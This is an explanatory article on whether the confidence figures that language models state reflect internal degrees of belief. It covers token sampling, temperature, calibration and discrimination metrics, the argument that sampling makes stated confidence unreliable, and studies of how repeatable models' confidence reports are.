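# Sampling and the reliability of language models' stated confidence

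## What are verbalised confidence and internal credence?

A large language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of human writing, that produces text one small piece at a time. The simplest way to find out how far to trust one of its answers is to ask the model how sure it is. It will usually write a number such as "95%", or a phrase such as "fairly confident". Researchers call this *verbalised confidence*, or stated confidence. They use it to compare models and to pick out answers that a person should check, and they often treat it as a measure of how strongly the model believes what it has written.

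Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, and normally think of it as a state inside the believer that helps explain what the believer does. Treating the number a language model writes as a measurement of its credence assumes that the model has such states and that the number depends on them. Either assumption may be false. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argued that the number cannot directly reveal a credence, because sampling picks it at random from several possible numbers.

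### How a model produces a reply

Software first cuts the text of a question into *tokens*: words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which revise each token's list in the light of the others. At the end it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means that the token is more likely to come next. The scores can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

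$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a number set by the user. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Taking exponentials makes every value positive without changing the order, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1.

*Sampling* then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again. In Keeling and Street's example, the text is "Who directed Fight Club?" and the first token picked may be "David". The network then runs on the question plus "David", and the next token may be "Fincher". The probability of the full name is the probability of "David" multiplied by the probability of "Fincher" given that "David" came first. Some users instead always take the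 most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

A model states its confidence by sampling tokens, as it does for any other text. When someone asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, one draw may produce "99" and the next "%". The procedure has no separate step for measuring confidence. If the network has an internal state that amounts to being sure, that state can affect the stated confidence only by raising the scores of some number tokens and lowering the scores of others.

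Suppose we ask a model "How confident are you that David Fincher directed Fight Club?" and only four replies have a non-negligible probability. The figures below are invented, the temperature is 1, and for simplicity we treat each reply as a single token.

| Reply | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 5 | 0.5 |
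| 99% | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 |

The right-hand column is the model's *report distribution*, the probability of each possible stated confidence in reply to one fixed prompt. A single reply shows only one row of the table. Two researchers who each asked once would record different numbers about two times in three (the chance of a match is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.34). One time in ten, a researcher would record 80 and might conclude that the model had real doubts about Fincher. The average of the distribution is 93.3%, which is not one of the values the model would state.

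Two kinds of probability are easy to confuse here. The "95%" is the model's stated confidence in its answer about Fincher, while the 0.5 in the same row is the probability that the model writes "95%". A model could be almost certain to write "60%", even though 60% expresses only moderate confidence in the answer.

### Ways of asking

A report distribution belongs to one prompt, and researchers use quite different prompts. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared several on models of the time such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a later addition for worded answers, the main forms are these:

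- A number with the answer: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer."
- A number in a second turn, once the answer exists: "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" Xiong and colleagues put this question in a fresh chat session. Other researchers keep the same conversation going.
- Several guesses with probabilities: "Provide your K best guesses and the probability that each is correct", where K might be 4. The idea is that listing rivals will discourage the model from putting everything on one answer.
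- Worded categories. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, asked for one of "very high, high, medium, low, very low" and converted the words to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

Researchers choose how to convert the words to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven phrases instead of five and counted "very high" as 1.0. An answer of "very high" would therefore count as 100% confidence in their paper but 90% in the one that offered five phrases.

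When a model is asked for its confidence in a second turn, its reply can depend on whether the answer appears in its own earlier message or in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this effect by asking six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions, placing the identical answer in either the model's message or the user's. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and worded confidence was 27 points higher. The effect on percentages ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. Because the question and answer were the same in both conditions, a difference in the evidence for the answer can't explain the change in confidence.

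Yang and colleagues tested 17 prompts on 11 models and found that the quality of the confidence scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the larger models, a prompt that asked for a probability, explained what it should reflect and gave five examples reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy to about 7 points. Larger models may also be less sensitive to wording, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared simple prompts such as "Provide the confidence that your answer is correct".

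Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence levels stated by language models were mostly between 80% and 100% and usually multiples of five. They suggested that the models might be imitating how people express confidence. A model could produce this pattern without any internal credence if it had learned from human text which numbers tend to follow confident-sounding answers. A model with an internal credence could also produce it by rounding the way people do.

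### What a credence is

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that Fincher directed Fight Club is nearly sure of it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing very strongly that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. The strong belief is about Paris, whereas the belief in a 99% chance is about a probability. A model that writes "99%" has produced a sentence about a probability, and it could do so without having any strong belief.

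Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. Suppose a person would pay up to 95 pence for a ticket worth £1 if Fincher directed the film. A *mentalist* holds that this person is in a real psychological state of being nearly sure, which, together with the wish for money, causes the willingness to pay. A *behaviourist* holds that the 0.95 is a summary of the person's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among gambles obey certain rules of consistency (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then exactly one set of credences will represent that person as maximising expected utility. Many economists treat credences as constructs derived from choices and see no need to look for them in the head.

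Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers collect stated numbers and counts of repeated answers, rather than the consistent patterns of choice that a behaviourist would collect. They also say that confidence offers insight into how a model processes a question, which it could not do if it were a construct that causes nothing. Keeling and Street also consider a more modest reading, on which researchers only want to get useful probabilities from a model, whatever produces them. They reject it because researchers in the field often say that they want *honest* models, and a stated number can be honest only if it matches something in the model.

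That argument fits some of the literature better than the rest. Yang and colleagues want a score that helps users decide how much to rely on a reply, and any number that matches the success rate would do that, whatever produces it. Yet they also list self-awareness of knowledge and uncertainty among the abilities a model needs, which is mentalist language. Keeling and Street claim only a general pattern with exceptions, which seems right. The vocabulary is still contentious. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a sketch by Jessica posted on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog in January 2026, a speaker responds to heckling by replacing "beliefs" with "pseudo-probability vectors".

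On a behaviourist reading of credence, one can ask only whether a model's stated confidence agrees with its choices. On a mentalist reading, one can also ask whether the stated confidence *tracks* an internal state, meaning that changes in the state cause changes in the stated confidence.

### Do language models have credences?

In July 2024, Keeling and Street concluded that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They did not rely on the models' own reports, because training on human text would lead a model to write "I'm 95% sure" whether or not it had any such credence.

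They find an argument from what models can do more promising. A model can navigate a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", and afterwards describe the layout. It may succeed because it holds graded expectations about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might explain the success equally well, so someone who attributes it to credences has to show why credences are the better explanation.

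Some evidence comes from *probes*, simple predictors that read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this does not show that the model has credences. A state that correlates with truth may not be a belief. It could be a desire, for example, if the strength of the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth of the statements. Even if the state is a belief, it may not come in degrees.

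Hofweber and colleagues raise a different worry, that models trained only to predict text do not generally have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of these models serve only to predict text, so a false representation that predicts text well is not defective. Further training that rewards truthful answers could change this, since truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. Chat models usually go through roughly this sort of training, so the worry applies less to the models people actually use.

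For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues offer a definition of credence that needs only next-token probabilities. One gives the model the question "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and compares the result with the total for assenting and dissenting together:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If "yes" and its equivalents have a total probability of 0.72 and "no" and its equivalents have 0.08, the credence in "yes" is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The formula excludes verbalised confidence, such as "I am quite sure", so that one can test whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. This makes credences easy to calculate, but it does not show that a state of strength 0.9 causes anything the model does, which is what a mentalist cares about.

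### Calibration and discrimination

Most studies never reach the question of internal states. They compare stated confidence with the facts, in one of two ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches "80%", 80% are correct. In symbols, $P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$ for every level of confidence $c$. The usual score is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

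$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

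The two can come apart completely. Imagine three models that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on the 80 right answers, 85% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.21 | 1 |
| C | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 65% on the other 40 (26 right) | 0 | 0.69 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B's stated confidence is too high on wrong answers and slightly too low on right ones, with an average error of 0.21 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85). Yet a user who knew to distrust answers given with 85% confidence would catch every mistake.

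Xiong and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-3.5 to work step by step through school mathematics problems. Its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10 because its accuracy rose from 28% to 80%, closer to its stated confidence. This was not a gain in self-knowledge, since its AUROC dropped from 0.65 to 0.55, meaning that its confidence had become slightly worse at picking out errors.

Model A also shows that calibration does not require any report of an internal state. A rubber stamp that printed "80%" under every answer would be just as well calibrated. Yang and colleagues make this point about any constant score equal to a model's overall accuracy. The point extends to model C, which also discriminates. Suppose 60 of the questions are about geography and 40 about law, and the model has learned from its training text that people are surer about geography. A rule that attaches "90%"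 to geography and "65%" to law would produce C's scores exactly, with no state that registers how sure the model is of any particular answer. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, warned in 2022 that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

Models sometimes give a stock number as their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers nobody could know, and on these the models tended to state 25%, a floor that stood for "I don't know", even where they were right far more often than that.

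Conversely, a model might report its credence accurately and still be poorly calibrated. If it has a credence of 0.95 in answers that are right only 60% of the time, and states 0.95, its calibration is poor because the credence itself is too high.

### Stated confidence in a current benchmark

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent test that scores stated confidence. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 2,500 very hard academic questions. The model is told to write an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks the answer against the correct one and copies out the confidence. If a reply contains no confidence score, o3-mini is told to enter 100, so a model that leaves it out counts as certain. The published results use root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the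 gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

In early 2025 GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* correctly, with a calibration error of 89%. That April Scale AI reported that OpenAI's o3 got 20.3% right while stating 55% confidence on average, for a calibration error of 34%. By late November 2026 the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second entry was less accurate but better calibrated, with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20%.

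These errors need careful interpretation because the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on a broad set of questions and gets 90% of them right. If someone collects the failures into an exam, the model will look very overconfident on that exam, even though it hasn't changed. The selection targeted models from 2024, so it probably explains more of the early scores than of the recent ones. The metric is also limited, since a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out.

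The protocol also determines how much of the report distribution we can see. Scale Labs sets the temperature to 0 where a model allows it, which amounts to greedy decoding. The Fight Club model would then write "95%" every time, and the 80, 90 and 99 would never appear. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, instead used each model's recommended settings. Where those settings involve sampling, the confidence recorded for an answer is one random draw from the report distribution.

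## Why would sampling make a stated confidence unreliable?

Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because a researcher who asks the Fight Club model once may get any of four numbers. Their objection proves less than it may seem to.

### The argument step by step

On Keeling and Street's definition, stated numbers would indicate credences *directly* if a model had a credence of c in a proposition exactly when it stated c. The argument then runs as follows:

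1. Stated numbers can indicate credences directly only if some mechanism makes the model's credence show up in the number it states.
2. The software picks the stated number by sampling.
3. So any mechanism that links the credence to the number has to pass through a random draw.
4. The draw could have come out differently, because several numbers had some probability.
5. So even if the model has a credence, it is partly a matter of luck whether the stated number matches it.
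6. Stated numbers therefore don't indicate credences directly.

Steps 2 and 3 describe how the software works, and nobody disputes them. Step 4 is true at ordinary settings, though not under greedy decoding. The reasoning is sound because if a model has one fixed credence and four possible replies, at most one of those replies can match the credence.

The weak point is the strict definition of "directly." A bathroom scale that is sometimes off by 100 grams doesn't always show a person's exact weight, but people sensibly rely on it. Rounding also prevents an exact match. If a model has a credence of 0.937 but only writes percentages in multiples of five, no sampled answer will state that credence.

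A more reasonable standard would accept any reply within, say, 5 points of the credence. If the Fight Club model has a credence of 0.95, it meets this standard nine times in ten, by writing 90, 95 or 99, and sampling causes the occasional miss. If its credence is 0.70, it never meets the standard. Sampling isn't the cause in that case, because the whole report distribution lies more than 5 points from 70.

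### What a single reply can still reveal

The argument gives reason to think that a single stated number can differ from the model's credence, but the number may still carry information about that credence.

Suppose a model can be in one of two internal states, nearly sure or doubtful, and that each state produces its own report distribution. The figures are again invented:

| Reply | Probability if nearly sure | Probability if doubtful |
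|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking the two states equally likely, asks once, and gets "95%". That reply is ten times as likely from the nearly sure state, so the researcher should now put the chance of that state at 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%. A reply of "80%" would instead put it at 20%, and a reply of "90%" would put it at 57%, barely changed from 50%. All of these replies are sampled at random, but most are still good evidence. How good depends on how much the probability of the reply differs between the two states.

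The example assumes that the internal state affects the weights. If both columns were the same, the researcher couldn't learn anything about that state from the replies, even by asking a thousand times.

### Indirect indication

Keeling and Street accept that the distribution of a model's reports can be informative. They suppose that someone asks a model about Fight Club 100 times, that "95%" is the most common reply, and that nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%. They say it would then be plausible to infer that the model is around 95% sure. This evidence is *indirect* because it comes from the pattern of replies rather than any single reply.

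The distribution of a model's replies depends on the temperature, which the user chooses, whereas a credence would presumably belong to the model. The table shows how the Fight Club model's replies change when the user changes only the temperature. The standard deviation measures how far replies typically fall from their average.

| Temperature | Probability of "95%" | Average reply | Standard deviation |
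|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 94.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 93.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 92.3 | 6.3 |

In this example, the user can nearly double the spread of the replies by changing the temperature, while the average moves by about 2 points. Temperature is therefore a serious problem for anyone who judges confidence by how consistent the replies are, but a small one for anyone who uses their average. The average would shift further if the distribution were more lopsided.

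Users can also cut off unlikely replies. In *top-p sampling*, the software draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. With p at 0.4, only "95%" would remain in the Fight Club example, so the setting alone would make the model look perfectly consistent. Keeling and Street propose using a temperature of 1 and no cut-off, since these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training.

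That removes the distortion, but they still see no reason to think that the undistorted distribution reflects a credence. Many researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat disagreement among its answers as uncertainty. This variation comes from the random choice of tokens, so it counts as uncertainty about the world only under an extra assumption, which researchers usually leave unstated. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this assumption *sampling faithfulness*. Inferring a credence from repeated stated numbers requires a similar assumption, that the weights in the lottery depend on the credence.

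### How much luck is involved?

Step 4 of the argument requires only that other replies had *some* probability. Suppose that a model writes "95%" in 99.9% of its replies. The argument still applies, but chance produces a different number in only one reply in a thousand, which is too rare to matter to researchers.

Whether sampling makes a stated confidence unreliable depends on how much the model's replies vary. A model also samples its answer when someone asks for the capital of France, but it writes "Paris" practically every time, so the answer is still good evidence of what the model has learned about France. Keeling and Street move from "doesn't indicate a credence directly" to "is an unreliable indicator", which requires a premise about how widely the replies spread. That premise is empirical and may be true of some models and questions and false of others.

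Some report distributions are quite narrow. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short premise and asked how probable a hypothesis was, before and after adding one more sentence of evidence. In a side experiment, two OpenAI models reasoned first and then stated a probability. Jhang measured the *entropy*, or randomness, of the number's first token and got 0.90 and 0.68 bits. For comparison, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and the invented Fight Club distribution has 1.76.

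Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the options are, so an even split between 94 and 95 has the same entropy as one between 5 and 95. Jhang's figures also describe how the stated confidence is sampled after the reasoning is written, so they leave out any variation between one piece of reasoning and another.

### Randomness or the missing mechanism?

Removing the randomness can show which premise matters more. Researchers can do this by using greedy decoding or by reading the probabilities before the software samples from them. With those probabilities, they can calculate the report distribution directly, at least when each reply is a single token.

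Without sampling, the Fight Club model writes "95%" every time, and the reply looks the same whether it comes from a credence or from imitating how sure people usually sound. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the distribution a model has learned from the sampling that comes afterwards, and points out that a token probability of 0.7 estimates how often a word comes next, which is not a degree of belief in a proposition. Removing sampling therefore exposes the learned distribution but does not make it a set of beliefs.

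Suppose instead that replies are still sampled at random, but engineers have shown that a certain internal state is a credence. They have also shown that this state shifts the distribution of replies so that the average reply always equals the credence. Single replies would still vary, and by Keeling and Street's definition they would still fail to indicate the credence directly. But one could estimate the credence by asking many times and averaging the replies, so hardly anyone would call the model's confidence unknowable.

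So the argument depends mostly on the missing mechanism, and randomness mainly makes each reply less precise. Keeling and Street's discussion of repeated sampling fits this reading, because the doubt that remains after they deal with the sampling settings is about the mechanism. They left open that someone might supply one, and interpretability researchers have since found candidates. For example, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a state formed after the answer causally supports the stated number. The sampling argument itself seems to have drawn no published reply.

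### A model of the errors

Psychologists and statisticians have long dealt with noisy reports, and their simplest model makes the discussion more precise. Let $c_i$ be the model's credence in its answer to question $i$, in percentage points, and let $r_{ij}$ be the number it states the $j$-th time someone asks. Then

$$r_{ij} = c_i + b + e_{ij}$$

Here $b$ is a bias that is the same for every question, and $e_{ij}$ is a random error that sampling produces and that averages zero over many replies. If the Fight Club model has a credence of 0.85, its average reply of 93.3% gives a bias of 8.3 points, and a reply of "80%" has a random error of −13.3 points.

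Asking the model again and averaging its answers reduces the random error but not the bias. A researcher also cannot tell from the replies how large the bias is, because a credence of 70% with an upward bias of 20 points produces the same distribution of replies as a credence of 90% with no bias. Telling them apart requires evidence about the credence other than the stated numbers.

What repeated replies do reveal is the size of the random error relative to the real differences between questions. The *repeatability ratio* is the share of the total variance (the squared standard deviation) that comes from differences between questions. Suppose the average stated confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points from question to question, and repeated replies to one question have a standard deviation of 8 points. Then the ratio is

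$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 8^2} = \frac{225}{225 + 64} = 0.78$$

This ratio of 0.78 is also the correlation to expect between two sets of replies to the same questions. It is fairly high, but single replies can still rank two answers in the wrong order. Suppose the average stated confidence of two answers differs by 15 points. If each gets one reply and the random errors follow a bell curve, the answer with the lower average will get the higher number about 9% of the time.

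The ratio depends on the questions as well as on the model. If a researcher asks only easy questions, so that average confidence varies by only 3 points between them, the same 8 points of noise give a ratio of 9 / 73, or 0.12. The model's replies are no noisier than before, but the differences between questions are smaller relative to the noise.

The error model is a simplification, partly because confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a model is certain, random error can only lower the confidence it states. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The prompts asked, for instance, how likely rain was on a random day in England in 2025. Replies varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as people's do. Some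 of this pattern is unavoidable, because numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ cannot have a variance above $m(1-m)$. The larger models' replies varied less than the smaller ones'.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the errors come from a process that psychologists have proposed for people, the *Bayesian Sampler*. On this theory, a person who has to judge a probability draws $N$ samples from memory or imagination, counts how many favour the event, and blends the count with a prior expectation centred on one half. If $\theta$ is the underlying probability and $\beta$ the strength of the prior, the judgements have

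$$\text{mean} = \frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

With ten samples and $\beta = 1$, an underlying probability of 0.95 produces judgements that average 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.06. An underlying probability of 0.5 produces judgements that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.13. So the bias here varies with the underlying probability, and it pulls judgements towards 0.5.

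This theory can be tested. The probability of A plus the probability of B without A should equal the probability of A or B, but a Bayesian Sampler with the settings above will miss this equality by an average of 1/12, or about 8 percentage points, and more repetition won't remove the gap. All four language models showed the kind of deviations that people show, but the data did not distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival theory in which noise corrupts each sample. A pull towards the middle also cannot explain why models usually state too much confidence in their own answers.

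### Repeatable measures of the wrong thing

A tape measure gives almost the same height for a person every time. If someone used it to estimate weight, the repeatability ratio would be close to 1 and the results would correlate with weight, because tall people tend to be heavier, but the tape would still be measuring height. An instrument has *validity* if it measures what its user takes it to measure, and repeating the measurement can't establish that.

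In the error model, the stable part of the replies could come from any feature of the question that influences the number in the same way each time, and not necessarily from a credence. A model that always gave one number for geography questions and another for law questions would have a repeatability ratio of exactly 1. The position of the answer in the conversation can also have a stable influence, and asking again with the same layout would only reproduce the shift that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

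Small models give a starker example. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The confidence a model states in repeated answers to the same question must therefore agree most of the time, because the model states almost the same confidence whatever the question.

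Researchers can test whether a measure is valid by comparing it with other measures meant to capture the same quantity. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, and probes, and found that they did not behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. This doesn't show which of them, if any, measures a credence, but where they disagree, at most one can be taken at face value.

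Another test is whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short records to judge, such as the past accuracy of a news source. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and says its report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. These numbers imply a 78% chance that the report is true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Potash asked for each number in a separate call and compared the model's direct estimate of the chance that the report is true with the implied one.

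Some questions came in three wordings, so Potash could separate gaps that changed with the wording from gaps that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap and about the same amount of noise, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, on a scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Averaging should therefore help much more with GLM's inconsistencies than with Gemini's, although the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the second-lowest noise but the largest share of persistent error, because it was almost exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

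The noise in this experiment comes from rewording as well as sampling, and the models were judging evidence, not their own answers. The experiment still gives a reason not to assume that the part of a stated probability that stays the same across repetitions is a coherent credence. If a model's judgements contradict each other under every wording, they cannot all accurately report one consistent set of degrees of belief.

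### Human reports are noisy too

A natural objection is that people's stated confidence varies too. Someone who says they are 90% sure on Monday may say 85% on Tuesday without having learned anything. If random variation disqualified stated confidence as evidence of a credence, it would also disqualify most of what psychologists know about human confidence.

Keeling and Street agree that reports vary, saying that a person with a credence of c is plausibly disposed to report numbers near c, but that any particular report is an unreliable indicator. They use this comparison with people to support indirect indication, and it fits the reading that the missing mechanism matters more than sampling.

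Work on human judgement also shows that random error can make people appear overconfident or underconfident. One line of research had generally found people underconfident, and another had found them overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data, depending on how they sorted it. They reproduced the effect with a model in which people have true judgements but random error disturbs what they report.

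For example, suppose a language model has perfectly calibrated credences. It has 90% credence in half of its answers and 60% credence in the other half, so 90% of the first half and 60% of the second half are right. When asked for its confidence, it states its actual credence 80% of the time and the other number 20% of the time.

- Sort the answers by *stated* confidence. Those marked "90%" are right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% of the time, so the model looks overconfident.
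- Sort them by their *true* probability of being right. For the answers with a 90% chance, the average stated confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, so the model looks underconfident.

The expected calibration error, which uses the first kind of sorting, is 0.06 for a model whose credences contain no error. Researchers who record one sampled number per question may therefore mistake miscalibration caused by sampling for error in the model's credences.

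In the example, average stated confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, because errors that average zero don't change the overall mean. Noise of this kind therefore could not produce the 35-point gap between o3's average stated confidence and its accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Using such noise to explain overconfidence was controversial for people as well. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (*Psychological Review*, 2000) criticized the explanation.

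Repeated human guesses contain information that a single guess leaves out. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, and later asked the same people to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found the same. If each person had read out one stored best guess both times, the second guess would have added nothing. The benefit from averaging suggests that each guess is a partly independent draw from what the person knows, much like a sample from a report distribution that reflects underlying information.

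The comparison is limited because those experiments concerned estimates of facts, and two guesses can be better than one even if neither reports a credence. The sources of variation also differ. A language model samples the number from a known probability distribution, and the user can make that distribution more or less even or turn sampling off, which nobody can do with a person. The variation is also easier to study in a model, since a researcher can collect a thousand replies to the same prompt without the model remembering the earlier ones.

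The link between credence and report is better supported in people than in language models. Both learn how to talk about confidence partly by imitating others. But people also hesitate, check and bet in ways that usually fit what they say, which is independent evidence that a state of confidence lies behind the number they give. A language model that merely imitated such people could reproduce their numbers, including the spread, without having the states behind them.

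## How much do stated confidences vary, and does averaging help?

The replies in the invented Fight Club example have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Few researchers have asked a real model many times for its confidence in one fixed answer and published the standard deviation. The closest studies varied in what they repeated, which affects what their numbers mean.

### Asking again

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) collected two rounds of confidence ratings from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The model answered trivia questions and rated each answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. Ratings of the same answers correlated at 0.63 between rounds, so one round predicted about 40% of the variance in the other.

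The 0.63 reflects how much the ratings moved when the prompt layout changed, so it is a poor guide to their repeatability from one draw to the next. In the first round, the instructions about confidence came at the start, and the model then wrote its answer and its rating. In the second, the prompt gave the question and the earlier answer, followed by the instructions. The paper also reports greedy decoding, so sampling noise should not account for the other 37% of the variance.

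A correlation also stays the same when every rating rises by the same amount, so average confidence could still differ between layouts. It changed by 18 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyses how 50 models filled in psychological questionnaires, in which three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two ratings matched exactly in 70.5% of cases, but their correlation was only 0.55. This can happen if most ratings fall on a few values, because exact matches are then common and the correlation depends on the minority that changed. Averages were much more repeatable. For 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires, each model's average rating in one had a correlation of 0.915 with its average in the other. These results are only a rough guide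 to confidence in an answer, because the averages combined different items and the ratings were self-descriptions.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, collected far more repeats. They gave Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events, 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the average stated confidence stayed near 50%. But an average over 296 questions can hide a wide spread in the stated confidence for each question, because high and low draws cancel out.

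*Calibration Is Not Enough* comes closer to measuring the spread for single questions. It had 11 models answer each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and measured how much the confidence varied within the largest group. The average standard deviation was under half a point on a set of science questions and about 2 points on a general-knowledge set called PopQA. Both are well below the 5.3 points of the Fight Club example.

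Stated confidence can vary this little and still be unreliable. In the same paper, confidence changed only about 3 points more on the science questions, and 7 points more on PopQA, when the answers differed in meaning than when they didn't. If a model gives two incompatible answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong, so a useful confidence score should often differ between them. On PopQA the models were also badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.61. Their stated confidence was steady partly because they gave nearly the same high number whatever they answered.

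### Round numbers

Models use only a few different numbers to state their confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B to label 872 extracts from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence each time. It used just eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. In each of four such datasets, it used no more than 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also repeated a few values, with the five most common making up 96% of its replies. On a 0–9 scale, Qwen3-32B mostly wrote 8 or 9.

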